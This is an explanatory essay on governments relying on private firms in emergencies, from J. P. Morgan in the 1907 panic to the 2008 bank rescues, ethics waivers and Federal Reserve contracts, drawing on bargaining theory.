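# Government dependence on private firms' expertise and capacity during crises

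## What governments lack in an emergency and firms can supply

Governments often depend on private firms during emergencies because the people who understand a failing bank, a leaking oil well or a new vaccine mostly work for companies, which also own most of the equipment. Sometimes the government has to turn to a firm it regulates, or even to the one that caused the harm. This dependence affects how fast a government can act, what it pays, and how much of the firms' information it can check.

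The Panic of 1907 in the United States is an early, well-documented example. The country had no central bank, so no public institution had the job of lending to a bank whose depositors all wanted their money at once. For about three weeks that autumn, J. P. Morgan, the most powerful banker in New York, and a small circle around him decided which institutions to save. Congress created a central bank, the Federal Reserve, in December 1913.

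### The Panic of 1907

On October 16 two speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, tried and failed to buy enough of a copper company's stock to dictate its price. Depositors ran on the banks connected with them. The New York Clearing House, a private association through which banks settled payments with each other, responded quickly to these runs. It examined Mercantile National Bank, where Heinze was president, announced that the bank was solvent, and promised support on condition that Heinze and his board resign. Tallman and Moen point out in *Lessons from the Panic of 1907* that the Clearing House could move fast because it already kept records on its members' finances.

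The runs then spread to the trust companies, state-chartered firms that took deposits much as banks did. According to Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907*, trusts held cash worth around 5 percent of deposits, compared with 25 percent at national banks. Most trusts did not belong to the Clearing House. When Knickerbocker Trust, one of the largest, ran short of cash, the Clearing House refused it a loan because it reserved its resources for members. The request went to Morgan, who sent a young banker named Benjamin Strong to examine the books. Strong could not establish in the time available whether Knickerbocker was solvent, and Morgan declined to lend. On October 22 the trust paid out about $8 million in three hours and suspended business. It reopened the following March with $2.4 million of new capital, which suggests that a lender with more time might have kept it open.

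Knickerbocker's closure turned a local run into a general panic, and Morgan changed course. Strong reached the Trust Company of America, the next trust to face a run, after two in the morning on October 23. By the afternoon he had told Morgan that it was basically sound, and about $3 million arrived just before closing time. Over the two weeks of the run, the trust paid out $47.5 million of its nearly $60 million in deposits.

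Treasury Secretary George Cortelyou met the leading bankers on the evening of October 23 and deposited $25 million the next morning. But by law he could deposit government money only in national banks, as ABA Banking Journal (2018) notes, and the trusts were in the worst trouble, so the money had to pass through the bankers. Cortelyou later testified to a congressional inquiry that the Treasury had not specified what the deposits were for and that the major financiers had decided how to use them. He could not recall how much each bank had received and did not know whether the Treasury had kept records. Tallman and Moen conclude that Morgan in effect controlled nearly all the rescue funds. By mid-November the Treasury's working capital was down to $5 million.

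Robert Bruner and Sean Carr, in Financial History (2023), give the government more credit. They put Cortelyou's deposits at $54 million to $64 million nationwide and cite an estimate of about $96 million for Morgan, so the gap in money was not enormous. But Morgan's loans came earlier and went to particular institutions on the edge of failure, which Bruner and Carr think may have mattered more than the totals. If they are right, the Treasury's main problem was less a shortage of money than having no way to work out which trusts deserved it and get it to them in time.

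### Four separate shortages

In 1907 the government lacked four things, many of which Morgan's circle and the Clearing House supplied. Two of the four were knowledge of the system and skilled people. The government needed to know which trusts were solvent and whose failure would bring down others, but its regulator oversaw only the national banks, not the trusts, which held state charters. It also needed people who could value a trust company's loans overnight, and Morgan could call on several young financiers who knew how.

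A government may also lack the capacity to produce whatever is scarce. In a banking panic the scarce product is cash, and the national banking system had no legal way to produce more of it quickly. As a substitute, the Clearing House issued loan certificates that banks could use to settle with each other, which released their cash for depositors. It issued more than $110 million of these in New York within about three weeks, although it had no legal authority to do so.

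Firms may also control the asset or infrastructure central to an emergency. Private banks, for example, ran the payment system. When the National Bank of Commerce announced that it would stop clearing Knickerbocker's checks, depositors took the decision as a vote of no confidence, and the run grew worse.

A government may lack information, skilled staff, production capacity or control of an asset, and these shortages are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. A reporting law can provide information, but not people able to interpret the reports. A government can borrow staff within days, while a factory may take years to build. A court order can transfer control of an asset overnight, but officials may not know how to operate it.

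Private firms don't always have what the government lacks, either. During the panic of 1907, nobody outside Knickerbocker, including Morgan, knew the current state of its books. Moen and Tallman (1999) think this helps explain why a central bank followed that panic and none of the earlier ones, since the trouble began among companies outside the Clearing House's control and the bankers' own arrangements no longer covered the system.

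### State capacity, information asymmetry and capture

In *Measurement and evolution of state capacity*, Savoia and Sen follow the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson in defining state capacity as the institutional capability of the state to carry out policies that deliver benefits and services to households and firms. Lindvall and Teorell (2017) treat it as a form of political power and ask what resources states use to project it. Under the first definition, a government that hires a contractor to do a job could still count as capable. For emergencies, it is more useful to define state capacity more narrowly, as what a government can do with its own staff, knowledge, equipment and legal powers. For example, a health ministry may have the legal power to order the vaccination of a city but employ too few nurses to carry it out.

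Information asymmetry means that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. A trust company's managers knew what loans backed its deposits, but its depositors did not, so news that Knickerbocker's president was an associate of Morse was enough to start a run. The problem can arise even when managers are honest, because a dishonest manager would also have told depositors that their money was safe.

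Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions shift towards the interests of the industry it oversees. For example, an aviation authority might drop a safety inspection because airlines find it expensive. Capture can happen without bribes or promised jobs, because regulators identify with people in the industry or know them. This is called cultural capture.

When a government needs bankers' expertise, it can come close to being captured by them, as the founding of the Federal Reserve shows. Liberty Street Economics' *The Final Crisis Chronicle* (2016), a history by two Federal Reserve officials, describes how Senator Nelson Aldrich took a Treasury official and three prominent Wall Street bankers to a private club on Jekyll Island and drafted a plan with them in secret. There was good reason to include one of the bankers, Paul Warburg, who was an expert on central banking. But under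 the plan, member banks would have elected the entire board of their district reserve bank, with more votes for bigger banks. The bill stalled in the Senate over the banks' dominant role. The 1913 act kept much of the design but put a board in Washington in control, whose members the president would appoint with the Senate's approval.

Consulting bankers about how to build a central bank seems defensible, but letting them choose who runs it seems less so. Congress accepted much of their advice but did not give them that choice. Coolidge Review's *Before the Fed, J.P. Morgan WAS America's Central Bank* disputes that the result was an improvement, arguing that the new governance exposed the institution to capture by politicians instead.

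### Why a government may not keep capacity idle

Governments would often waste money by keeping their own bankers, engineers and factories on standby. Suppose a standby team costs $50 million a year and is needed once every forty years on average. The team costs $2 billion per emergency, before interest, and is worth having only if it saves more than that compared with hiring firms when the emergency comes. Skills also decay without use. An engineer who has spent ten years waiting for a blowout is probably worse at stopping one than an engineer who drills wells every month. And nobody knows which emergency will come, so a self-sufficient government would need many such teams.

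Keeping permanent staff can still be worth the cost when the potential loss is large. Liberty Street Economics puts the fall in American output during the 1907–08 recession at more than 10 percent. If a permanent staff of examiners had prevented even a small part of that loss, the savings would have covered decades of their salaries.

It also helps if a government's emergency capacity has ordinary work to do. The Federal Reserve's founding act gave it continuing tasks, including supplying an elastic currency and supervising banks more closely, so its staff have work between panics. This seems the better model where it is available, but a government can build capacity for one crisis and the next can begin elsewhere. Moen and Tallman observe that the crisis of 2007–09 centered on investment banks without direct access to the Federal Reserve, much as the 1907 panic had centered on trusts outside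 the Clearing House.

Some reliance on firms is reasonable, but it becomes harder to defend when a government has contracted out so much that it can no longer do the work or supervise it. Critics call this condition the hollowed-out state.

### How buying help in a crisis differs

In ordinary procurement, a government writes down what it wants, invites bids, compares them, and can start again if it dislikes the offers. Officials can check a supplier's past work and withhold payment if the product fails.

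A crisis leaves little time and few suppliers. In 1907 Strong had only hours to judge Knickerbocker, and an inconclusive answer had the same effect as a bad one. Five trust company presidents formed a committee that year to rescue other trusts, but they couldn't collect enough money and went to Morgan like everyone else.

The quality of advice is hard to check, even long afterwards. On October 23, 1907, the *New York Times* carried a statement by George Perkins, one of Morgan's partners, that named the Trust Company of America as the "sore point" in the panic. Withdrawals rose from about $1.5 million the day before to $13 million that day. Tallman and Moen report that one historian argues the statement was a deliberate attempt to confine the panic to a sound institution that the financiers could save, and that Morgan's son-in-law replied that no banker would start a run that might spread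 to his own bank. Officials reading the newspaper that morning could not have known whether the statement was deliberate manipulation.

The firm advising the government may also be liable for the harm. A company that will pay damages based on the size of a spill probably has the best data on it, and also gains from a low estimate. A government would normally avoid an adviser with such a conflict of interest, but in an emergency there may be nobody else who knows the equipment.

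Later cases differ in which of the four things the government lacked. The last row of the table concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has them can run and alter it.

| Firms and emergency | Knowledge of the system | Skilled people | Productive capacity | Control of the asset or infrastructure |
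|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and asset managers, 2008 financial crisis | What troubled securities were worth and who held them | Staff able to value and manage them | Little: the government could supply money | Loans, securities and trading systems |
| BP, 2010 oil spill | Condition of the well | Deep-water drilling engineers | Rigs, ships and undersea robots | The well and the equipment on it |
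| Vaccine makers, COVID-19 | Trial data and production methods | Scientists and process engineers | Factories and supply chains | Patents and production lines |
| Social media and phone platforms, COVID-19 | How posts spread and how the phone software works | Engineers who maintain the systems | Little | Feeds, accounts and operating systems |
| Management consultancies, various | Little at first, more once they run a program | Managers and analysts at short notice | Little | Little, unless they operate the system |
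| Frontier AI developers, AI incidents | Logs, training records and test results | Researchers who know the model | Large computing clusters | Model weights and the servers that run them |

Consultancies mainly supply people, whom a government could in principle hire for itself. BP and the AI developers have something in every column.

### Needing help and accepting terms

Even when a firm can supply everything the government lacks, officials do not have to give it what it wants. The last large rescue of 1907 shows what can happen when they overlook this. In early November the brokerage Moore and Schley was close to failure. It had pledged a large block of shares in the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company against its loans, and a forced sale would have pushed down an already weak market. Morgan backed a plan for U.S. Steel, the largest steelmaker, to take over the shares and pay with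 its own bonds. The deal used no scarce cash, but it also let U.S. Steel absorb a competitor, so the company wanted assurance that the government would not object.

Elbert Gary and Henry Frick, representing U.S. Steel, went to see President Theodore Roosevelt. They told him that an important firm would fail within the week without help, and that U.S. Steel would benefit little from the purchase and was willing to make it only to prevent a wider crash. Roosevelt recorded this in a letter to the Attorney General that day, which The Public printed in *The President and the Steel Trust* (1909). He wrote that he had not learned the firm's name and that he felt it "no public duty of mine to interpose any objection."

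Four years later the administration of Roosevelt's successor sued to break up U.S. Steel. Its lawyers argued that the visitors had misled Roosevelt, and that a loan of no more than six or eight million dollars against the Tennessee shares would have solved that part of the brokerage's trouble. Roosevelt replied in *The Trusts, the People, and the Square Deal*, "I was not misled." He pointed out that U.S. Steel's share of national production had fallen from a little under 58 percent in 1906 to a little over 54 percent in 1910, despite the purchase. The U.S. Supreme Court found for the company in *United States v. United States Steel Corp* (1920) and took Roosevelt's prior approval into account when it considered the purchase.

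Roosevelt may well have been right about the steel market. But his figures do not show whether the brokerage needed a sale or only a loan, and on November 4 he had no independent way to find out. He had the legal power to object and reason to think that the market needed U.S. Steel's money. He accepted the company's terms, which were that it would get an entire competitor without government objection, and he accepted its explanation of why nothing else would work. A government can need a firm's help without having to accept the firm's terms or its account of the alternatives.

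## How dependence turns into bargaining power

In November 1907 Roosevelt needed U.S. Steel's money, and U.S. Steel wanted his assurance that he would not object to its purchase of the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company. A government and a firm usually need each other in an emergency, and the terms they reach depend largely on how well each could manage without the other.

According to Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere. During a bank run, a government badly wants cash and expert judgment and can find few alternative suppliers, so both factors make it dependent on the firms that have them. Emerson drew mainly on research on small groups, but he meant the theory to cover larger groups too.

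If Emerson is right, power belongs to a relationship and not to either party alone. A bank that can dictate terms to one government may have to accept another's. Power can also exist without being used, and it becomes visible when one side demands something the other would rather not give. Roosevelt never pressed U.S. Steel to make a loan instead of a purchase, so he never tested how much power he had over the company.

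Emerson listed four changes that would make an unequal relationship more equal. If the government is the weaker side, it could place less value on the firm's help or find another supplier. It could also give the firm more reason to want something the government controls, or cut off the firm's alternatives, for example by agreeing with other governments on common terms. He distinguished these from "cost reduction," in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. Cultural capture can have this effect by making the bankers' terms easier for officials to accept without reducing the government's need for the bankers.

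### Structural and instrumental power

In the 1970s the political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar argument about investment. He argued that business holds a privileged position in politics because governments rely on firms to invest and produce. If a policy displeases firms, they invest less and the economy suffers, even if nobody organizes a protest. Lindblom called this an "automatic punishing recoil." Fred Block likewise argued that governments lean towards policies that encourage investment, even when business leaders do nothing to promote them.

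Structural power is the influence a firm has because the government needs what it does. Instrumental power comes from activities outside the firm's main business, such as lobbying, campaign donations and the promise of jobs for former officials. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* (2014), Culpepper and Reinke explain the difference through poker. Structural power is the hand a player holds, and instrumental power is everything else, including her poker face and the other players' hopes that she will give them a job.

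Critics doubt that business is as privileged as Lindblom argues. *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis* (Macartney, Howarth and James, 2020) reviews their main objections. Firms spend a lot on lobbying, which would be odd if governments already adjusted their policies to suit them, and they often lose anyway. Lindblom's argument is also rather general for an emergency. The fear that companies will invest less may discourage a government from raising taxes, but it does not determine what happens when a minister asks a particular bank for help.

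Culpepper and Reinke argue that a firm can use structural power deliberately, by telling the government that it will refuse a deal and can live with the consequences. The firm's fallback, meaning what it gets without an agreement, makes the refusal believable.

### How fallbacks divide the gains

A simple model from economics shows why fallbacks matter so much. Suppose that a deal between a government and a firm is worth V in total. If the talks fail, the government gets d_G and the firm gets d_F, so the deal creates V − d_G − d_F more than the two would have had without it. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, two evenly matched bargainers each get their fallback plus half of this extra value. The firm's share is therefore:

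d_F + (V − d_G − d_F)/2

The numbers in this table are only an illustration.

| Situation (V = 100) | Government's fallback, d_G | Firm's fallback, d_F | Firm gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Government finds a better alternative | 60 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| Firm finds a better alternative | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In the second row, the government gains 20 from an alternative it never uses. If it had spent 15 creating that alternative, perhaps by keeping a second supplier in business or employing its own engineers, it would still be 5 better off. A standby team can therefore be worth its cost even if it never handles an emergency, because having one lets the government get better terms from firms.

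Delay usually hurts the government because its fallback gets worse as the emergency goes on. If another week of bank failures cuts the government's fallback, d_G, from 20 to 0 and nothing else changes, the firm's share rises from 45 to 55. But waiting can also destroy some of V, the value that a deal would have saved. If V fell from 100 to 80 in the same week, the firm's share would stay at 45. A firm benefits from stalling only if the government's fallback falls by more than the combined fall in V and the firm's own fallback.

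A healthy firm can often hold out in negotiations, while a failing one usually can't. In a book review of a study of the 2008 bank rescues, Schelkle (2015) relates the rescues to a war of attrition, a game in which the more patient player gets the better result.

The model simplifies real negotiations by assuming that both sides know V and each other's fallbacks. It also treats the firm as a single party, although a bank's managers, shareholders and creditors can want different things.

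### Washington and London in October 2008

The bank rescues of October 2008 are a fairly good test because several governments faced much the same problem within a few weeks. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt on September 15, and other institutions failed or came close within days. The American and British governments lent to banks, guaranteed their debts and offered to put money into them in return for shares (recapitalization).

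Banks wanted the government's loans and guarantees but didn't want it as a shareholder. State capital reduces the value of existing shares, gives officials a reason to interfere in management, and marks a bank as one that needed rescuing. Jamie Dimon, the head of JP Morgan, told his board that taking the money was "asymmetrically bad for JP Morgan." Both governments wanted the strong banks to take it anyway, because if only the weak banks did, investors would know which banks were weak, and taxpayers would own shares only in the worst ones.

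On October 13, 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, a former head of Goldman Sachs, called the chief executives of nine large banks to a meeting with the main bank regulators. Wells Fargo and JP Morgan were in good health, with market values down 7 and 13 percent from pre-crisis levels, compared with 47 percent for the other large banks. Wells Fargo's chief executive complained that he had no reason to be there. Paulson pointed to the regulators and replied, "you're going to get a call tomorrow telling you you're undercapitalized." He added that the bank would then be unable to raise money privately. All nine banks accepted government capital, for a total of $125 billion.

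HSBC was in a similar financial position, with its market value down 14 percent. The British government wanted it to join, partly to protect the weaker banks from embarrassment, but HSBC refused and threatened to go to court. It sent the head of its British business, rather than its chairman or chief executive, to meetings with the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister. A senior government adviser later told Culpepper and Reinke, "We couldn't force HSBC."

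Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to where the banks earned their money. Wells Fargo earned all of its income in the United States and JP Morgan earned 75 percent of its income there, so American regulators could seriously damage their future profits. HSBC earned about 22 percent of its income in Britain and made more profit in Hong Kong. In a short account of the research, Culpepper calls structural power a relationship of mutual dependence, in which HSBC was strong because Britain mattered relatively little to it. This extends the work of Lindblom, who was mainly concerned with how much the country needs its firms. A bank can be large in a country's economy and still have to obey its regulators if it earns all its money there.

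Weak banks had little choice in either country. Fred Goodwin, the head of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), reportedly compared his talks with the government to a drive-by shooting. Barclays is harder to explain, because it was fairly weak and depended heavily on its British business, yet it also avoided state capital. Culpepper and Reinke argue that it could do so because HSBC refused first, which ended any chance of a compulsory scheme and left Barclays time to raise money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi.

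The British offer was probably not too expensive for healthy banks, since Culpepper and Reinke judge that the American plan cost them about as much in total. The British government asked for a 12 percent dividend, while the American plan charged 5 percent at first. But the American plan also included warrants, rights to buy the banks' shares later at their September 2008 price, which cost healthy banks more as their shares recovered. Culpepper and Reinke also point out that Barclays paid its private investors more than the government was asking.

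The law is a more serious complication, because British officials said they had no legal power to buy shares in a sound bank against its will. Culpepper and Reinke answer that American banks could also have sued, and that only a bank with little to fear from its regulator would threaten to sue. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. By their account, British officials never made a threat like Paulson's, so nobody knows whether HSBC would have given way to one.

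### What the rescues cost taxpayers

By 2013 the American government had gained an estimated $8 billion to $10 billion from its bank investments, excluding its rescue of carmakers and its mortgage relief. Britain had lost an estimated $14 billion on the $111 billion it had put into two banks. Culpepper and Reinke attribute this gap to HSBC's refusal.

Their own figures suggest that the refusal explains only part of the difference. The American warrants brought in a little over $4 billion, about $3 billion of it from Wells Fargo, JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs. Healthy banks also paid dividends and fees, but to erase a loss of $14 billion, HSBC would have had to contribute far more than those three banks paid for their warrants. Much of the difference probably came from how badly the rescued British banks did afterwards. The evidence that HSBC could refuse and Wells Fargo couldn't is much stronger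 than the evidence about what this cost the public.

France and Germany fit the pattern reasonably well. Deutsche Bank earned 27 percent of its income in Germany, and its chief executive, Josef Ackermann, said publicly that it would be a shame to need taxpayers' money. The German scheme then attracted only the weakest banks. In France, Crédit Mutuel objected more strongly than any other healthy bank, but it earned 94 percent of its income at home and gave in. However, BNP Paribas also took part, even though it earned only 47 percent of its income at home. Four countries are too few to show how much foreign income a bank needs before it can refuse.

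### Woll and collective inaction

Woll (2016), in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, agrees that lobbying does not explain why some rescues cost taxpayers so much more than others. But she focuses more on whether banks acted together than on the strength of any single bank. She compares Germany with France, two large economies where banks provide much of the credit, and Ireland with Denmark, two small ones coming out of housing booms. In each pair, taxpayers did better in the country where the banks organized together.

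French bankers all worked in Paris and talked to each other and to regulators every day. They helped design a joint body that borrowed with government backing to supply banks with cash, and all the major banks accepted state capital together. German banks belonged to three separate groups of commercial, mutual and savings banks, each with its own association. They shared the cost of some early rescues but stopped cooperating as losses grew.

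The Irish and Danish governments began their bank rescues with commitments of similar size, worth 328 percent of annual national output in Ireland and 256 percent in Denmark. Denmark had learned from a Nordic banking crisis in the 1990s, and its banks already had a private fund for dealing with failures. In 2008 the Danish government agreed to back the fund if it ran out, and the banks agreed to keep paying into it. Irish bankers dealt with their government alone or in pairs, never as an industry, and the state paid for the rescue by itself, at a net cost of 22.3 percent of annual output by 2011.

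Woll compares these talks to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A government can't let the whole banking system collapse, so if the banks fail to organize a rescue, it has to swerve and pay for one itself. Lack of organization normally weakens an interest group, but in this case it can leave the industry better off.

| Country | Share of income earned at home | Did the banks join a common plan? | Result for taxpayers, Culpepper and Reinke (2013 data) | Result for taxpayers, Woll (2011 data) |
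|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wells Fargo 100%, JP Morgan 75% | Yes | +$8–10 billion | – |
| United Kingdom | HSBC 22% | No | −$14 billion | – |
| France | Crédit Mutuel 94%, BNP Paribas 47% | Yes | +$1 billion | +€2.4 billion |
| Germany | Deutsche Bank 27% | No | −$55 billion | −€16.6 billion |
| Denmark | – | Yes | – | +€0.7 billion |
| Ireland | – | No | – | −€35.7 billion |

Germany's estimated loss is far larger in the later figures than in the earlier ones, even after currency conversion, so rankings based on such totals can change. Schelkle asks whether banks' power is better measured by the risk the public carried at the height of the crisis or by the final cost. The two measures would give opposite answers for Denmark, where the government promised more than twice the country's annual output but ended with a small gain.

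### Where the two accounts conflict

Culpepper and Reinke see Ackermann's refusal in Germany as a deliberate use of power by a bank that did not need the German government's goodwill. Woll sees it as the end of an attempt at coordination that divisions among German banks had already made difficult. These explanations imply different remedies. If foreign income is the problem, governments need to agree on terms with each other so that a bank has nowhere else to go. If the problem is poor coordination, a government could do more by organizing its own banks before a crisis, as Denmark's had.

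They disagree most directly about Britain and the United States. Schelkle reports that Woll's earlier book, *The Power of Inaction* (2014), describes the large American banks as refusing a collective solution while Britain imposed its terms. Culpepper and Reinke think the British banks got the better deal. The October 13 meeting seems to support Culpepper and Reinke on the narrow question of recapitalization, since all nine American banks took the money. But Woll has a point that the American terms were gentle on the weak banks. None of the nine chief executives lost his job, while the British government removed the heads of both banks it rescued.

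Ireland fits Culpepper and Reinke's theory least well, though they did not study it. Its banks were failing and had no good fallback, so the government should have been able to set the terms, yet it paid more than any of the others relative to the size of the economy. The bargaining model suggests why. A firm in a terrible position can still get a great deal if its failure would hurt the government more. Suppose a bank's fallback is 0 but its collapse would leave the government 60 worse off, so d_G is −60. With V still at 100, the bank's side gets 80.

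It also matters whether "the bank" means its managers and shareholders or the institution itself. A government can remove a failing bank's managers and take most of its shares but still have to cover its losses to protect depositors and other lenders. RBS's chief executive, Fred Goodwin, had no power over the terms of its rescue, but the government still had to rescue the bank. Schelkle concludes that in a crisis governments have more to fear from the weakness of private firms than from their strength. She also attributes much of the difference between Ireland and Denmark to incompetence, which neither theory of power includes.

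In *Comment on The Power of Inaction by Cornelia Woll*, Jensen (2016) argues from the American and German cases that officials, like banks, can threaten not to act. A government's threat is only as credible as its fallback. After the shock of Lehman's failure, American officials believed they could not leave the crisis to the market, and banks presumably saw this too.

### Power and beliefs about power

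A government that expects firms to cut investment may drop a policy before anyone complains. An outsider sees only that the policy disappeared, which could equally be the result of lobbying or a mistaken fear. Macartney and colleagues note that researchers often have only the final policy to go on, which makes structural and instrumental power hard to tell apart. Lobbyists can also create the fear of lost investment. The political scientists Andrew Hindmoor and Josh McGeechan argue that a business with good connections can appear structurally powerful when it isn't.

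Stephen Bell and Hindmoor respond by making officials' beliefs part of the theory. In their work, as Macartney and colleagues describe it, ideas and institutions affect how much influence a firm gains from its economic position. A bank can therefore lose power without any change in its business if officials stop believing its warnings or the state becomes better at regulating it. This seems right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers have to find out what officials believed at the time.

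Culpepper and Reinke accept that beliefs matter but prefer to study negotiations, which leave records and witnesses. Their British case also suggests that structural power is more than a belief. Officials designed a scheme that included HSBC and learned only afterwards that the bank would refuse and that they could not credibly threaten it. If HSBC's power had existed only in the officials' minds, its refusal would not have surprised them.

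Governments probably often overestimate a firm's fallback, too. Large financial firms routinely threaten to leave when a government proposes limits on executive pay, but no exodus had happened when Culpepper and Reinke wrote. In the bargaining example, a government that thinks the firm's fallback is 40 when it is 10 might concede 60 where 45 would have been enough.

To avoid this mistake, a government needs people who can judge a firm's claims about itself. The British government made Paul Myners, who had spent his career in finance, a minister so that he could negotiate with the banks. It also relied on Shriti Vadera, a former investment banker, to settle how large the rescue should be. A consultant on the negotiating team thought everyone accepted the figure because of her credibility. But neither Myners nor Vadera could get HSBC to join the scheme, and Culpepper and Reinke found no evidence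 that a lack of expertise explained the policies either country chose.

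## Wall Street staff and contractors in the 2008 financial rescue

The British government brought two people from finance into its negotiations with the banks in 2008. The American government used the industry's expertise on a larger scale. People from finance helped design and run the rescue, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) and the Treasury paid firms to value and manage the assets involved. Critics suspected that these people and firms were too close to the banks to get a good deal for the public.

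### The people who designed the bank rescue

In February 2008 Paulson, who had left Goldman Sachs for the Treasury in 2006, asked his staff to work out with the Federal Reserve what the government could do in a banking collapse. Their memo, later known as the "Break the Glass" plan, listed four options: buying banks' hard-to-sell mortgage assets, insuring mortgages, refinancing them one by one, or buying shares in the banks.

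*Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018) describes how the government went from the first option to the last. David Nason and Jeremiah Norton were the Treasury officials responsible for policy on financial institutions, and Dan Jester was a contractor there. Paulson preferred to buy assets and have private managers look after them, because he disliked anything that resembled nationalization. In September he asked Congress for $700 billion to do this through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). His staff doubted the plan and wanted the law to give the Treasury wider powers. The final version, passed on October 3, also let the Treasury buy any other financial instrument if that was necessary for stability.

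The team dropped the asset purchases within days. Banks held an estimated $2 trillion of distressed assets, and more than 20,000 mortgage securities were eligible, each backed by a different pool of loans. The Treasury's advisers expected that even a small test auction would have to wait until December. Buying assets would also add little to a bank's capital unless the government paid more than their book value, whereas a dollar invested in the bank itself could support $8 to $12 of lending.

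Jester and colleagues had to make the shares attractive to healthy banks because the Treasury had no legal power to force a bank to take the money. The shares carried no voting rights, and banks could keep paying dividends to their other shareholders. In the first draft, the cost to the bank started at 5 percent and rose by about one percentage point a year. In the final version, it stayed at 5 percent, below the market rate, for five years and then rose to 9 percent.

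Before settling the terms, Paulson asked for outside opinions, including from the investor Warren Buffett, who favored generous terms. Buffett had recently committed $5 billion to Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that would receive the money, so the program would affect his own investment. His advice may still have been right, and few people knew more about investing in troubled banks.

Paulson chose Neel Kashkari, a Goldman vice president in San Francisco until 2006, to run TARP, as the trade press reported in *Paulson picks GS alumnus to run bailout*. Timothy Geithner, who led the New York Fed and succeeded Paulson at the Treasury in January 2009, was a career official, not a banker, but some of his advisers came from finance. Common Dreams' *Lack of Scrutiny for Geithner Aides* (2009) names Lee Sachs, from the investment firm Mariner, and Gene Sperling, who had received pay from Goldman.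 Geithner's aides helped oversee the bank rescue and draft new financial rules, in posts that did not require Senate confirmation.

Private firms sometimes designed whole programs. In early October 2008, JPMorgan Chase and other companies brought the New York Fed a plan to support money market funds, which hold short-term debt and promise investors ready access to their cash. The New York Fed would lend to five new companies, which would buy debt from the funds. The firms that ran the program would contract with those companies instead of with the New York Fed. The program opened in November, but no fund used it.

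### Ethics waivers

American law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and ethics rules also cover dealings with a former employer, but the government can waive these rules. On September 17, 2008, the day after the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG), the White House counsel's office and the Treasury issued waivers that let Paulson deal with Goldman. According to Channel 4's *Paulson and Goldman Sachs*, he later told Congress that it would have been wrong to step aside.

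The waiver stated that the government's interest in Paulson's participation outweighed the risk that people would question its integrity. City Ethics thinks this was the right way to weigh the matter, but objects that the Treasury's own general counsel's office granted the waiver. Lawyers who advise a Secretary every day would find it hard to refuse him a waiver during a crisis.

Stephen Friedman, chairman of the New York Fed's board of directors, owned Goldman stock and sat on Goldman's board. This became a problem when Goldman converted to a bank holding company in September 2008 and came under the Federal Reserve's supervision. In a statement published by the House Oversight Committee (2012), Friedman said the New York Fed requested a waiver for him that October. He had already been told to expect to lead the search for a new president if Geithner left.

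The New York Fed also gave waivers to staff. On September 19 Geithner approved one for a senior official who held shares in AIG and General Electric and was helping to decide how to treat both companies. The ethics office argued that the official's work was critical and the holdings were small, at less than 5 percent of the official's financial assets. It also worried that selling the shares might break securities law, since the official now had inside information. Preventing the conflict would have required a rule against owning such shares before the crisis, but the New York Fed's code of conduct covered banks and major bond dealers, not companies like AIG.

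### Contracts to value and manage assets

Central banks normally lend against assets that are easy to value, but in 2008 the Federal Reserve lent against, or helped to buy, complicated mortgage securities and parts of a global insurance company. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the regional Reserve Banks lacked the expertise to evaluate these assets and hired firms to do it. According to GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), the Reserve Banks awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million from 2008 through 2010, nearly all through the New York Fed.

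| Program | Contracts | Fees, 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency loan to AIG | 19 | $212.9 million |
| Maiden Lane (assets from the investment bank Bear Stearns) | 42 | $158.4 million |
| Purchases of government-backed mortgage securities | 6 | $81.4 million |
| Maiden Lane III (securities AIG had insured) | 12 | $57.0 million |
| Short-term lending to businesses | 5 | $43.4 million |
| Maiden Lane II (AIG mortgage securities) | 9 | $27.9 million |

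The New York Fed set up the three Maiden Lane companies to buy assets from failing firms or their trading partners. It chose the asset manager BlackRock to run all three portfolios and paid it $181.8 million to value and sell securities and negotiate with other firms. It also hired Morgan Stanley to study how AIG might sell its businesses.

The contractors' fees were small compared with the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, which peaked at more than $1 trillion. Borrowers or program income covered most of the fees. The quality of the contractors' work mattered far more than what they charged, because their valuations affected how much public money was at risk.

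The New York Fed awarded almost two-thirds of its contracts without competition, and these accounted for 79 percent of the fees. It usually cited a lack of time. The day after announcing a program to buy companies' short-term debt, it picked the bond manager PIMCO to run the program. PIMCO started work three weeks before the parties signed the contract.

Lack of time is a good reason to skip competition when first hiring a firm, but a weaker reason to keep the contract going for years. Federal agencies must generally limit an urgent contract to the time needed to replace it through open bidding, and to no more than a year. The New York Fed is not subject to those rules. Some of its most expensive contracts lasted more than two years, and a few could have run for ten. Yet it held a competition for managers of its mortgage purchases in as little as four weeks, which suggests that it could often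 have opened emergency contracts to other bidders within a few months.

Firms repeatedly won work because they were already familiar with it. BlackRock got the contracts for the second and third Maiden Lane companies partly because it had already valued the assets for AIG. The accounting firm Ernst & Young received $10.7 million for work on the first Maiden Lane, and later got a second contract, without competition, that came to $70.9 million. Each choice saved time but also increased the chosen firm's knowledge advantage over its competitors.

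### Contractors with other clients

An asset manager hired by the government may learn which securities the government plans to sell, while also managing similar securities for private clients. The New York Fed tried to prevent misuse of this information through its contracts, which could require a firm to seat its government team on a separate floor, monitor the team's emails, and restrict its members' personal trading. The Richmond Fed avoided a conflict of interest by not considering BlackRock for work on Bank of America, which owned a large stake in BlackRock.

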